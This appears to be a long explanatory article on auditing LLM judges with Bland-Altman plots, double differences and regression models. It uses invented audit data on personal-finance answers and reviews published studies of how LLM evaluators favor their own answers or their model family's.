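A Bland-Altman plot has one point per answer. The vertical axis is the difference between the two scores, the horizontal axis is their mean, and horizontal lines mark the bias and the two limits. A scatter plot of one score against the other contains the same information, but its points crowd along the diagonal, where differences are hard to see. The horizontal axis is the mean because the answer's true quality is unknown and the mean is usually the best estimate of it. Using the expert score alone would create an artificial trend, because that score is also part of the difference. If the experts scored an answer too low, its point would move left and up.

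The bias and the limits are estimates, and the limits are the less certain of the two. The standard error of the bias is the SD divided by √n, where n is the number of answers. For each limit it is larger:

standard error of a limit ≈ 1.71 × SD ÷ √n

The factor 1.71 comes from adding two variances. The bias has a variance of SD²/n. The SD is also an estimate, with a variance of about SD²/(2n), so 1.96 × SD has a variance of about 1.96² × SD²/(2n), or 1.92 × SD²/n. The sum is 2.92 × SD²/n, and the square root of 2.92 is 1.71. Bland and Altman rounded 2.92 to 3 in 1986 and gave the more exact figure in a longer 1999 paper, *Measuring agreement in method comparison studies*. The flow-meter data came from only 17 people, so the upper limit of 76 liters per minute had a wide 95% confidence interval, from 41 to 110.

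Whether the agreement is good enough depends on what the scores are for. Bland and Altman advise deciding how much disagreement is acceptable before collecting data, partly because this affects the sample size needed. They accepted a new device for measuring blood oxygen despite its statistically significant bias of 0.42 percentage points, because its limits of agreement, −2.0 and 2.8, were narrow enough for clinical purposes.

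An audit of a judge usually needs two tolerances. If someone will act on single scores, for instance as rewards in training, the limits of agreement matter. If the scores only serve to compare the averages of two policies, the scatter mostly averages out, and the judge's bias needs to be the same on both. In the invented audit of personal finance answers, suppose the auditor decides in advance that single scores should be within 2 points of the experts' and that the biases on the two policies should differ by no more than 0.3.

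### One plot for each policy

An auditor checking whether a judge treats policies differently needs a separate plot for each policy, whereas doctors comparing two instruments can often put all their patients in one plot.

Suppose the auditor has made the scoring criteria stricter since the first round of the audit and repeated it with 100 new questions. The experts' averages are still 6.0 for policy P and 6.5 for policy Q, but the judges' scores have dropped by about half a point. These are the results for judge A, which comes from P's model family:

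| Judge A minus experts | Policy P | Policy Q |
|---|---|---|
| Bias | +1.1 | +0.4 |
| SD of the differences | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Limits of agreement | −1.25 to 3.45 | −1.95 to 2.75 |
| 95% interval for the bias | 0.86 to 1.34 | 0.16 to 0.64 |

Judge A fails both tests. Its upper limits are well above 2 points, even allowing for their standard error of about 0.2. The gap between the biases is 0.7, with a standard error of √(0.12² + 0.12²) = 0.17. Its 95% interval runs from about 0.37 to 1.03, entirely above the tolerance of 0.3. Because of this gap, judge A puts P ahead by 0.2 points, while the experts put Q ahead by 0.5.

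This interval treats the two sets of answers as independent. Since both policies answered the same questions, the auditor could also calculate the gap for each question and base the interval on the spread of those gaps. That interval would be narrower if some questions lead the judge to overrate both policies' answers.

If the auditor had pooled all 200 answers in one plot, the bias would have been 0.75 and the limits −1.70 to 3.20. Judge A would have looked somewhat lenient, and the auditor would have had no reason to suspect from those three numbers that the judge was changing the order of the policies.

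The gap of 0.7 has several possible causes. Judge A might favor answers that sound like its own, or P might make more of the mistakes that judge A overlooks in anyone's work. Judge B, from Q's family, helps to narrow this down. Its bias is +0.3 on P and +0.6 on Q. Subtracting judge B's gap from judge A's gives the double difference:

double difference = (1.1 − 0.4) − (0.3 − 0.6) = 0.7 − (−0.3) = 1.0

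As in the first round of the audit, this double difference is the two judges' combined extra credit. The experts' scores cancel out, so the judges' own averages (7.1 and 6.9 from A, 6.3 and 7.1 from B) give the same result: 0.2 − (−0.8) = 1.0. The auditor can calculate the double difference for each question and use the spread of those values to get an interval. If their SD is 1.8, the interval for 100 questions is about 0.65 to 1.35.

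An error that both judges share also cancels out. Suppose policy P learns a wrong method for calculating the cost of a loan and presents it confidently, and both judges accept it. Their scores for P rise by 0.5, but the experts' scores don't rise.

| Bias against the experts | A on P | A on Q | B on P | B on Q | Double difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | +1.1 | +0.4 | +0.3 | +0.6 | 1.0 |
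| After | +1.6 | +0.4 | +0.8 | +0.6 | 1.0 |

Judge B used to underrate P relative to Q by 0.3 points and now overrates it by 0.2, but the double difference is unchanged. An audit report should therefore give all four biases alongside the double difference.

Some recent benchmarks use double differences to measure favoritism. In *GAUGE* (2026), which evaluates AI agents in conversations with simulated users, two judges scored agents on a 7-point scale. Claude Opus 4.8 scored Claude agents higher than GPT-5.5 did, and its margin over GPT-5.5 was 0.75 points larger for Claude agents than for other agents. With an older pair of judges, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4, this double difference was 0.67. *GAUGE* attributes it to judges' preference for their own family and calls the measure scale-invariant. The measure cancels a judge's constant harshness, but not a difference in how much of the scale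 each judge uses. If the Claude agents really were two points better than the rest, the GPT judge might score them two points higher, while a Claude judge that spread its scores more widely might score them 2.7 points higher. The double difference would then be 0.7 without any favoritism.

*K-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of scientific tasks, uses the same subtraction. It takes the gap between a judge's scores for itself and for other models, then subtracts the gap between those same models in the other judges' scores. GPT-5.6 Sol was the strictest of the three judges but was noticeably less strict with itself. It also ranked GPT-5.6 Luna, from the same developer, second of nine, while both other judges ranked it fourth. *K-Bench* states that its design can't distinguish a family effect from an honest disagreement about quality.

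### When the bias changes with quality

A judge can be generous to bad answers and harsh on good ones. Statisticians call a bias that rises or falls with the size of the thing measured proportional bias, and in a Bland-Altman plot it appears as a slope. *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (2026) looks for one form of it, score compression, by checking whether a model's scores have a smaller SD than the human ones. The slope of a Bland-Altman plot depends on nearly the same comparison:

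covariance of difference and mean = (variance of judge scores − variance of expert scores) ÷ 2

The plot therefore slopes upward whenever the judge's scores vary more than the experts', and downward whenever they vary less. A judge's scores can vary more because it exaggerates real differences or because it makes larger random errors, so the slope may have nothing to do with proportional bias.

The invented audit shows how large this artifact can be. Suppose the true quality of P's answers has a variance of 2.25. Judge A's errors have a variance of 1.19 and those of the experts' average 0.25, which sum to 1.44, the square of the SD of 1.2. The judge's scores then have a variance of 3.44 and the experts' 2.50, and the plot slopes upward by 0.18 points per point, though the judge's bias is the same at every level of quality. If the judge instead compresses real differences by 30% and makes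 errors of the same size as before, the variance of its scores falls to 2.29. The slope is then −0.05, which looks flat because the judge's errors hide a serious compression.

The choice of horizontal axis can change the sign of the slope. In *Comparing methods of measurement*, Bland and Altman (1995) compared 200 blood pressure readings from a finger device with ordinary arm readings. The difference, finger minus arm, correlated at −0.14 with the arm reading, +0.44 with the finger reading and +0.17 with their average. They concluded that the average is nearly always the better choice. The *Bland-Altman plot* page in the manual for MedCalc, a statistics program, mentions a 2008 proposal by Krouwer to plot against the reference instead if it is a gold standard.

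Krouwer's argument is reasonable for judges, because plotting against the average works best when both methods make errors of similar size, and four experts together may well be more accurate than the judge. For the judge without compression, plotting against the experts' scores gives a false slope of −0.10, which is closer to zero than the 0.18 from plotting against the mean. Plotting against the judge's own scores would be worst, with a false slope of 0.35.

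The experts' separate scores allow a better estimate, because their disagreements reveal how large the error in their average is. The auditor can then calculate the judge's slope directly:

slope = covariance of judge and expert scores ÷ (variance of expert scores − variance of the experts' error)

For the judge that compresses differences by 30%, this gives 1.575 ÷ (2.50 − 0.25) = 0.70, the correct value. The formula assumes that the judge's errors are unrelated to the experts' errors. That assumption would fail if, for example, polished writing led both the judge and the experts to give scores that were too high.

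*Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting Questions for LLMs* (2025) reports a pattern that may be partly this artifact. A judge and human raters scored how biased language models' answers were. The humans scored higher than the judge where the judge's score was low and slightly lower where it was high, which the paper describes as compression in the human scores. But the comparison sorts the answers by the judge's score. The answers the judge scored low include some that it scored too low by chance, and the human scores for those will tend to be higher even if neither the judge nor the humans compress their scores.

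Compression also makes a judge look biased toward the weaker policy, but it can't explain all of judge A's estimated gap of 0.7. The experts rate Q only 0.5 points higher than P, so even a judge that gave every answer the same score would produce a gap of 0.5.

### Scales with ends, and differences that cluster

On a scale from 0 to 10, a judge can overrate an answer by at most one point if the experts gave it a 9. The possible points on the plot therefore form a diamond, widest in the middle and narrowing to a point at each end. The formula for the limits of agreement doesn't account for this. Judge A's upper limit on P is 3.45, but a judge can't overrate an answer by that much if the experts scored it above 6.55.

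The scale's upper limit makes the judge look fair to strong policies. If the scale stops at 10 and the experts give a policy 9.5 on average, the judge's bias on it can't be above 0.5. In *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026), an LLM judge was within one point of the average of 16 experts on most answers. But the scale only went from 1 to 5, and on at least some criteria both the judge and the experts gave scores near the top, where it is hard to be more than a point apart. In medicine, the usual remedy for scatter that changes with the size of the measurement is to take logarithms, but this doesn't suit judge scores, whose scatter tends to shrink at both ends of the scale. Harder questions would help more, because they bring the scores down toward the middle.

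Most judges also give whole numbers, and nobody knows whether the step from 3 to 4 represents the same difference in quality as the step from 8 to 9. When a scale has few steps, many answers fall on the same point in the plot, so the size of each point should show how many answers it represents. *Skewed Score* (2025) offers a statistical model for such scales. It assumes that each answer has an underlying continuous score, shifts that score by a bias term for each grader, and converts the result into a category. In its worked example, the human graders consistently scored higher than the automated ones, which explained a low Krippendorff's alpha that might otherwise have looked like random disagreement.

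With yes/no verdicts, every difference between judge and reference is −1, 0 or 1. The bias then equals the judge-truth gap, and the limits of agreement add little to the counts of true and false positives and negatives. A judge that only picks the better of two answers gives no scores to subtract, so the auditor needs estimators designed for pairwise choices.

A shared blind spot causes a different problem, because it affects some answers strongly and others not at all. Suppose judge A overrates 90 of P's answers by an average of 0.75 points, and the other ten, which all contain the same mistake about compound interest, by an average of 4.25. The bias is still 1.1, and the SD is still 1.2 if the differences within each group have an SD of about 0.6. But around nine of the 100 points are now above the upper limit, compared with the two or three expected from a normal distribution, and a histogram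 of the differences has a second, smaller hump.

The distinction matters because Bland and Altman allow a consistent bias to be corrected by subtracting it from every score. Here, subtracting 1.1 would leave the 90 ordinary answers about a third of a point too low and the ten bad ones more than 3 points too high. Before correcting anything, the auditor should therefore read the answers above the upper limit, which are few and may share a mistake.

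### Repeated scores and a noisy reference

If a judge scores each of 100 answers three times, the auditor still has only 100 answers, and treating every run as a separate point would make the standard errors too small. The auditor can average the three runs, but the limits then describe averages of three scores. If the judge will give only one score in use, the auditor can correct for this by adding back the variance that averaging removed, which for three runs is two thirds of the variance between runs on the same answer. When Bland and Altman made the equivalent correction for two readings per meter, the SD rose from 33.2 to 37.7, close to the 38.8 they had found with single readings.

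Averaging more runs rarely reduces the scatter much. If judge A's repeated scores for the same answer have an SD of 0.5, averaging three runs reduces the SD of the differences only from 1.2 to 1.13. The rest of the scatter comes from the experts' noise and from judgments that judge A repeats in every run.

Noise in the reference also widens the limits, which makes the judge look less consistent than it is. Suppose a single expert's scores deviate from true quality with an SD of 1. Even a perfect judge would have limits of ±1.96 against that expert, and ±0.98 against the average of four such experts. The held-out comparison that He and colleagues used is fairer. With the average of three experts as the reference, the SD of the differences in the invented data is 1.15 for the remaining expert and 1.23 for judge A. Judge A is therefore only slightly less consistent than an expert, and its main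 fault is its bias.

Noise in the human scores doesn't explain every disagreement, though. When He and colleagues looked only at the code summaries on which human raters agreed most, GPT-4-turbo still scored significantly below the human baseline on every criterion.

A reference can also be precise but measure something other than what the auditor intended. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) compared one judge with two groups of people who had rated the same 1,600 summaries. The judge's scores correlated at 0.43 to 0.61 with those of three experts, but at only 0.03 to 0.07 with those of five crowdworkers. Both groups' averages were reliable, so the crowdworkers weren't answering at random, and correcting for noise would not have exposed the problem. The experts' scores predicted the crowdworkers' scores no better than the judge's did, so the two groups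 apparently valued different things. A report of a judge's bias should therefore identify who supplied the reference scores.

### Published comparisons

*Evaluating RAG-Fusion with RAGElo* (Rackauckas, Câmara and Zavrel, 2024) is an early study of AI judges that includes a Bland-Altman plot. It evaluated two versions of a system that answers questions about Infineon sensors. Both looked up documents before answering, and one also searched with several rewordings of the question. The LLM judge's ratings were 0.12 higher than the experts' on average, with limits of agreement from −1.17 to 1.41. The Spearman correlation between the judge's and experts' ratings was 0.59. Rackauckas and colleagues concluded that single ratings were not fully reliable but that the judge could still rank systems.

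The plot doesn't really support that second conclusion. Rackauckas and colleagues present one plot for the whole comparison, and their correlations pool both systems. A bias of +0.42 on one system and −0.18 on the other would also average 0.12, and it could easily reverse a ranking. This matters here because the experts found the system with reworded questions more complete but less precise, while in one set of direct comparisons an LLM judge preferred it in 49% of cases and the other system in 14.5%. Rackauckas and colleagues suspect that the judge gave more weight to completeness. They could have checked by plotting each system and each criterion separately.

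*Towards Understanding Bias in Synthetic Data for Evaluation* (2025) also includes a Bland-Altman plot, for ratings of how relevant a text passage was to a search. It reports a bias of about 0.28 in the LLM's favor but also describes it as a "small negative bias", with limits of agreement of −2.1 and 1.62. The bias should be the midpoint of those limits, which is −0.24. Perhaps the difference was human minus LLM, which would fit the paper's statement that the LLM was more lenient but would not explain the 0.28. Anyone who reports a bias should state which score they subtracted from which.

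*Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System* (2026) compares grades from a human and Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, on 20 handwritten university exams, each marked out of 20. The human's marks minus the AI's averaged −0.68, with limits of agreement of −2.01 and +0.66, so the AI was slightly more generous. The paper includes a plot and a test that found no sign that the differences weren't roughly normal. With only 20 exams, each limit has a standard error of about 0.26 marks, and the AI's most generous grades could plausibly be 2.5 marks above the human's.

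Other studies report signed differences without a Bland-Altman plot or limits of agreement. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (Morabito, McDonald and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to an analysis by policy. Its participants worked with GPT or Claude models to produce images, job application messages and humorous acronyms. GPT-5 scored the results from 1 to 5, and three human raters who didn't know which model had been used scored 54 submissions per task. GPT-5's scores were 0.33 points higher than the humans' on submissions made with GPT models and 0.15 points higher on those made with Claude models.

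The difference of 0.18 was not statistically significant (p = 0.07). The 95% interval implied by that p-value is roughly −0.02 to 0.38, so the result is compatible with no favoritism or with a fairly large amount of it on a scale that spans only four points. The reference was also weak, since the human raters' scores correlated with one another at only 0.30 on average. Because GPT-5 was the only judge, a double difference can't be calculated. Having a Claude model score the same submissions would have made it possible to tell whether the gap was peculiar to GPT-5.

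*When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026) compared two AI judges with an unusually good human reference. Nine people scored 300 answers by a small GPT-2 model from 0 to 100, and their scores correlated at 0.97 on average. Both judges ran on a local computer and scored each answer three times. Llama 3 8B gave the same score all three times for 97.3% of the answers, and Qwen 2.5 7B did so for 92.3%. But Llama's scores were on average 23.0 points higher than the humans' and Qwen's were 9.5 points higher, and they correlated with the human scores at only 0.28 and 0.34, respectively.

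Tiwari reports these biases with a scatter plot but no limits of agreement. The limits can be estimated from the confidence intervals for the biases, which imply SDs of about 24 points for Llama and 22 for Qwen. On a 100-point scale, the limits would run from about −24 to +70 for Llama and from −33 to +52 for Qwen. Subtracting the bias would therefore not make either judge accurate, and neither would averaging more runs, because repeated scores for the same answer typically differed by less than a point.

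The two judges' scores also correlated more with each other (0.53) than with the human scores. Shared errors would produce that pattern, but the data can't show whether either judge favors its own model family, because every answer came from the same policy.

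## Separating self-preference from real quality

A judge that usually prefers its own answers may be right to do so, because its answers may be better. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) examined this using tasks with checkable answers. Stronger models favored their own answers more, but those answers were often better. The harmful kind of self-preference, choosing one's own wrong answer over a right one, persisted mainly on questions where the judge itself had done badly.

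Researchers have therefore tried to remove quality from the comparison. The simpler measures remove only part of it, or leave another explanation open.

### From the raw win rate to a control group

Suppose judge A in the invented audit also answers the 100 finance questions, then compares each of its answers with policy Q's. The experts prefer judge A's answer on 60 questions and Q's on 40. Judge A chooses its own answer on 52 of the 60 questions where the experts prefer it and on 18 of the 40 where they prefer Q's, for a total of 70.

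| Measure | Result | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Raw win rate | 70% | Judge A's answers are better |
| Win rate minus true win rate | 70 − 60 = 10 points | Ordinary mistakes, which partly cancel |
| Win rate where its own answer is worse | 18 ÷ 40 = 45% | Judge A can't tell which answer is better |
| The same, minus the rate for another model's equally bad answers | 45 − 40 = 5 points | The other model's answers are even worse |

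Subtracting the true win rate corrects for judge A's skill at writing answers. But Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, show that the difference has two parts that pull in opposite directions:

win rate − true win rate = share of own answers that are worse × rate of choosing them − share that are better × rate of rejecting them

For judge A, this is 0.40 × 0.45 − 0.60 × 0.13, or 0.18 − 0.08 = 0.10. The formula has the same structure as the judge-truth gap, so its two parts can also cancel. The result also depends on the judge's ability. A judge that picks answers at random has no preference, but it would score −10 points here and +20 points if its own answers were better only 30% of the time.

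The third measure uses only the questions where the judge's own answer is worse, so choosing it is always a mistake. The coin-tossing judge would now score 50%, which looks like strong self-preference. Real judges may come close to guessing on these questions, because a model that got a question wrong often has trouble recognizing the right answer.

The last measure adds a control group. For each of the 40 questions, the auditor finds an answer by another model that the experts also rated below Q's, and judge A compares that answer with Q's. Suppose judge A chooses the other model's answer 16 times. Judge A then chooses a worse answer 40% of the time when another model wrote it and 45% of the time when the answer is its own. Only the 5-point difference can be self-preference, and with 40 questions that is two choices, which could easily be chance.

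### Replacing the judge's wrong answer

Roytburg and colleagues applied this control to four earlier studies of self-preference. They took questions on which the judge's answer had lost to a reference model's answer, and found substitute answers by other models that had lost to the same reference answer. The judge compared its own answer, and then each substitute, with the winning answer, in both orders. The researchers recorded the probability that the judge assigned to each vote instead of counting votes. They subtracted the average probability for the substitutes from the probability for the judge's own answer and tested whether the mean difference was above zero.

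The work covered 16 models, nine data sets and 37,448 comparisons. An answer key or an executed test determined which answer was worse for mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions. Other language models decided this for translations, summaries and open-ended questions, so those labels may contain errors.

Roytburg and colleagues attribute 89.6% of the measured self-preference to the judges' uncertainty. About half of the results lost their statistical significance. These cases show how much the outcome varied:

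| Judge and benchmark | Questions | Vote for its own worse answer | Vote for another model's worse answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B, AlpacaEval | 1,476 | 49.8% | 50.0% | −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MATH-500 | 129 | 32.9% | 37.6% | −4.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B, MMLU | 50 | 62.0% | 42.7% | +19.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, MMLU | 58 | 65.4% | 42.1% | +23.3 |
| Gemma 2 9B, AlpacaEval | 324 | 43.5% | 20.6% | +22.9 |
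| GPT-4, news summaries (CNN) | 59 | 49.2% | 67.0% | −17.8 |

The smallest Qwen model behaved just like the coin. Larger models showed a real effect, especially on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. The difference for Qwen 2.5 on MMLU rose steadily with size, from 2.8 points at 3 billion parameters to 19.3 at 72 billion. However, strong judges make few mistakes, so the estimates for them are based on few questions.

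A large model's wrong answers might also be more convincing than a small model's, which would look like self-preference. Roytburg and colleagues checked this by using only substitutes from models of similar accuracy, and got results consistent with the main ones, though less precise. The same was true when they kept only substitutes that gave the same wrong answer as the judge. This second check is close to the test of putting one mistake into another model's words.

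The negative result for GPT-4 is harder to interpret. The substitutes for its summaries came from Llama 3.1 405B, DeepSeek V3 and Hermes 3 405B, which are all newer models. Their summaries also lost to the reference summaries, but perhaps by a smaller margin than GPT-4's.

The 89.6% figure matches the plain average of the percentage reductions for 50 combinations of judge and data set, excluding the news summaries. Some of those reductions exceed 100% because the judge favored the substitutes. Capping them at 100% lowers the average to about 85%, which doesn't change the conclusion much. The average also gives a judge with 20 usable questions as much weight as one with 2,000.

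The control removes every reason for choosing a wrong answer that doesn't depend on who wrote it, not just uncertainty. On the MMLU questions that Qwen 2.5 72B got wrong and the tiny Llama 3.2 1B got right, Qwen's own wrong answers received 99.6% of the vote against Llama's right ones, but other models' wrong answers still received about 87%. If the judge were only unsure, that figure would be near 50%. There are probably few such questions, but the results look more like a shared blind spot than guessing.

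Roytburg and colleagues support their interpretation by showing that the spread of a judge's votes (their entropy) was similar for its own answers and for the substitutes, with a correlation of 0.85. This suggests that authorship doesn't change how confident the judge is, but it doesn't show that the judge's confidence is low.

### Comparing judges on the same answers

An auditor can also cancel out answer quality by keeping the answers fixed and changing the judge. The crossed design of Awuni and colleagues makes this possible for family preference, and the arithmetic shows why comparing candidates within one judge is misleading.

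The four families (Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi) form six pairs. In each pair, the judge gives one point of support to the winner, or splits it if the two presentation orders produce different winners. Each family appears in three pairs, so a judge's average support scores for the four families always add up to 6 ÷ 3 = 2.00. A judge that gives one family more must give the others less in total.

| | Qwen | Yi |
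|---|---|---|
| Support from its own family's judge | 0.620 | 0.497 |
| The same judge's average support for the other three families | (2.00 − 0.620) ÷ 3 = 0.460 | (2.00 − 0.497) ÷ 3 = 0.501 |
| Difference within one judge | +0.160 | −0.004 |
| Average support from the other three judges | 0.544 | 0.421 |
| Difference between judges | +0.076 | +0.076 |

The other judges also gave Qwen's answers more than the average support of 0.5, so about half of the Qwen judge's apparent bias reflected the answers' real quality. By contrast, the Yi judge rated its own family's answers as about average, while the other judges rated them as poor.

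Awuni and colleagues derive this result in general. Let a family's strength be how far its average support from all judges lies above 0.5, and let its match effect be the further support that it gets from its own family's judge. Then:

difference within one judge = 4/3 × (strength + match effect)

difference between judges = 4/3 × match effect

The factor 4/3 arises because the four families' deviations add up to zero, so the other three average −1/3 of the first. The first formula contains the family's strength, so a strong family's judge will tend to look biased in any data set. In this data set, the families' ability, estimated from their wins and losses, correlated at 0.95 with the difference within one judge and at −0.24 with the difference between judges.

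The lifts measured between judges were 8.4 points for Gemma, 7.6 for both Yi and Qwen, and 3.4 for Llama, an average of 6.7. Repeating the judging with four smaller judges at higher numerical precision gave an average of 6.6. Leaving out the Qwen judge reduced the average to 3.7, so the size of the effect depends on the panel. A panel with one judge from the same family as a candidate reached a different result from a balanced panel in 18.5% of comparisons.

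Awuni and colleagues also checked their result against human preferences. Two annotators who didn't know the sources agreed on 266 pairs, 248 of which had verdicts from all four judges. In a regression on those pairs, belonging to the judge's model family had a coefficient of 0.370, which multiplies the odds that the judge favors an answer by about 1.45. Adding the human verdict to the regression changed the coefficient to 0.382, so human-rated quality did not account for the effect.

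This check is weaker than it looks, because the design almost guaranteed the result. Every judge evaluated every pair, so each answer was evaluated by one judge from its own family and three from other families, whether or not people preferred it. Family match and human preference were therefore uncorrelated, and adding one to the regression could hardly reduce the coefficient of the other. A more informative test would be to take the answers that only their own family's judge preferred and count how often the annotators agreed with that judge.

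Such a test matters because a difference between judges need not be an error. Perhaps Qwen's answers are thorough, and the Qwen judge rewards thoroughness while the other judges give it too little weight. Or one judge may be better than the others at recognizing good answers, including those from its own model family.

Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, provide some evidence against the second possibility. They had eight current models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen, answer 620 questions from practicing US physicians. Each model then ranked all eight answers to each question without knowing which model wrote each one. For each answer, the researchers subtracted the rank its own author gave it from the average rank the other seven judges gave it. Differences in leniency between judges don't affect this measure, because every judge assigns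 the same eight ranks.

On average, judges ranked their own answers 1.22 positions higher than the other judges did (95% interval 1.18 to 1.26). All eight judges did this, including some whose answers the others ranked among the weakest. If those judges were simply more perceptive, they would have ranked their own weak answers lower than the others did. One of the seven other judges always came from the same model family as the answer's author, so any family preference would make the estimate slightly too low. The effect was smaller in simulated conversations with patients, at 0.53 to 0.62 positions.

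Self-preference doesn't appear in every setting. In the experiment by Chae and colleagues, ten models judged sets of ready-made story elements, first blind and then with labels. Kimi K2.6 scored its own sets 1.09 points higher than other models' sets on the 7-point scale, and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B scored its own 0.90 lower. But nearly every judge gave Kimi's sets high scores. A regression that adjusted for each judge's severity and each model's skill at choosing elements still put the average self-preference at 0.18 points, the same as the plain average of the ten judges' gaps. The estimate fell to 0.003 without two judges that gave almost every set the same few scores.

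Excluding judges after seeing their scores is debatable, so the researchers also kept all ten and let the effect vary by judge. The average effect was then not significantly different from zero, but the individual effects had a standard deviation of 0.41 to 0.63 points, depending on the criterion, so some judges favored their own sets while others marked them down.

*Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) also found effects in both directions among 20 models, with eight favoring their own answers, nine disfavoring them and three close to neutral. The study used pairs of answers that two other models had scored within 0.25 points of each other on a 10-point scale. It measured how often a judge chose its own answer whichever answer came first. The baseline was how often the judge did the same for a randomly designated answer in pairs that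 did not include its own. LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answer in 74.1% of pairs, against a baseline of 43.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own in 19.3%, against a baseline of 42.2%.

Yang and colleagues' baseline also removes preferences for length or style, as they argue, but only on average, because it mixes the answers of many models. A judge that prefers long answers and writes long ones would still appear to favor itself. Their measure compares answers within one judge and relies on two scoring models to equalize quality.

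### Regression models

A regression can estimate several of these effects at once. The model in *Play Favorites* is:

judge's score = constant + judge's leniency + judge's slope × human score + self-preference + family preference + effect of the criterion + error

The self-preference term applies only when the judge wrote the answer, and the family term applies only when another model from its family did. In one of the paper's simulations, the slope is 0.8 and self-preference is 0.25. If human raters give two answers 0.5 each, the judge gives its own answer 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.65 and the other answer 0.40. When the judge's own answers are worse than the rest, the same 0.25 partly makes up for their lower quality, and the average scores look fair.

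Three trained raters and the models themselves scored the real data, 5,364 answers from nine models, on up to six criteria. The estimated self-preference effects were small, but so were the differences between good models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o differed by about 0.02, roughly the size of the self-preference.

Random errors in the human scores weaken this method. They make the estimated slope too shallow, so the regression subtracts too little of the real difference in quality and counts the rest as self-preference. In the invented audit, true quality has a variance of 2.25. With a single expert, whose errors have a variance of 1, the estimated slope is 2.25 ÷ 3.25 = 0.69 of its true value. Since Q's answers are half a point better, 0.31 × 0.5 = 0.15 points of real quality are misattributed. Judge B's self-preference for its relative Q looks 0.15 too large, and judge A's for P looks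 0.15 too small. With four experts, the error falls to 0.05.

Noise in the reference therefore makes judges from strong families look more biased and judges from weak families look less biased. *Play Favorites* shows this pattern in its main results, with positive self-preference for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and negative self-preference for Llama 3 8B. But noise is probably not the whole explanation. The findings held up when the researchers replaced the human scores with those of judges from an excluded family, and Llama's negative result came largely from faithfulness to the source, a criterion on which human raters saw little difference between the models.

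If every judge scores every policy, the auditor can add a term for each policy to the regression. Like the comparison between judges, this term accounts for the policy's average quality without using human scores. As with the double difference, the auditor needs a third judge to estimate each judge's self-preference separately.

The UK AI Security Institute's framework, *Skewed Score*, uses terms of this kind. Besides the grader's severity, its model can include a term for the policy, a term for each combination of grader and policy, and a term for each question:

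underlying score = average + grader + policy + grader-policy combination + question + grader-question combination

The method is Bayesian, so it produces a range of plausible values for every term. It can also produce estimates for graders with few scores by using information from other graders of the same type. The paper demonstrates the model only on simulated data. In its self-preference example, an automated grader tends to score answers from a model in its own family higher than those from another family, but the ranges overlap, and the paper recommends collecting more data.

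In this model, the data cannot determine whether a policy's high scores belong to the policy term or to its combination terms, so the split depends on the model's prior assumptions. If judge A's combination term for P is higher than its term for Q, some of that difference may therefore still reflect quality. An auditor can avoid this problem by using the double difference of the four combination terms.

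The question terms show which questions get higher scores from all graders. If all the AI judges overlook the same mistake on a question, the question will look easy in the statistical model. Including human graders exposes this, because their scores for that question will be lower than the judges' by more than the humans' general severity explains.

### Why judges favor their own answers

*LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024) proposed that judges favor their own text because they recognize it. It found that self-preference grew linearly with a model's ability to identify its own writing, including after training made that ability nearly perfect. But recognition can't fully explain self-preference. The judges in the study by Awuni and colleagues never saw their own answers, and in the preference leakage experiments GPT-4o favored the models it had trained without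 being able to pick out their answers. When Roytburg and colleagues repeated the original summarization tests with their control, both GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo chose their own worse summaries less often than other models' worse summaries.

A second explanation is that judges favor text they can easily predict. Awuni and colleagues measured the probability the judge assigned to each answer. The average log-probability per word piece was −0.69 for answers from the judge's own family and −1.38 for the others, which corresponds to typical probabilities of about 50% and 25%. Adding this measure to their regression reduced the family coefficient by 61%, from 0.299 to 0.116.

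That percentage doesn't measure how much of the family preference is caused by familiarity. Adding a variable to this type of regression can change the other coefficients for purely mathematical reasons, and some other property may make an answer both predictable and good. The measurement also covered only the first 400 characters of each answer. A direct test would vary how predictable answers are while keeping their quality the same.

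Chae and colleagues take their blind round as evidence against familiarity as a cause of self-preference, but the round could not test familiar wording, because the story elements were fixed sentences that none of the ten models had written. Each model had recognizable habits in choosing elements (a simple classifier identified the model 51% of the time, compared with 10% by chance), so its own sets should have seemed familiar, yet there was no clear self-preference on average. This is the expected result if self-preference depends on familiar wording. The preference leakage results also suggest that wording matters, since removing an answer's style cut the leakage by about half.

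Uncertainty explains why judges accept so many wrong answers, but it can't alone explain why they favor their own answers, because a judge that guesses will choose its own answer and another model's equally often. But when a judge can't tell which answer is correct, familiar wording may influence its choice. This would fit the finding that harmful self-preference is most common on questions the judge gets wrong.

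Labels that identify the author can also shift scores. Six of the ten judges tested by Chae and colleagues raised their scores for work labeled as their own and lowered them for work labeled as another model's. In a follow-up with research proposals, the "own" label raised scores for novelty but lowered them for feasibility. Yet when Ansari and colleagues revealed which model had written each answer, self-preference fell slightly, by 0.09 positions. Chae and colleagues used phrases such as "your own selection", while Ansari and colleagues used model names, and a judge may not connect a name like GPT-5.6 Terra with itself. Labels can't explain the results of blinded studies.

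Familiar wording is currently the best-supported explanation for self-preference, though most of the evidence is correlational. It also fits both of the main studies, even though their headline results seem to conflict. One attributes nearly 90% of self-preference to something else, while the other finds a clear preference in every model family it tested.

The two results are different quantities. Across the 50 combinations behind the 89.6% figure, judges gave about 39% of the vote to their own worse answers and about 34% to other models' worse answers. Roytburg and colleagues report how much of the 39% remains after subtracting the 34%. Awuni and colleagues compare judges with one another, which cancels the errors that all judges make, so their 6.7 points correspond to that remainder.

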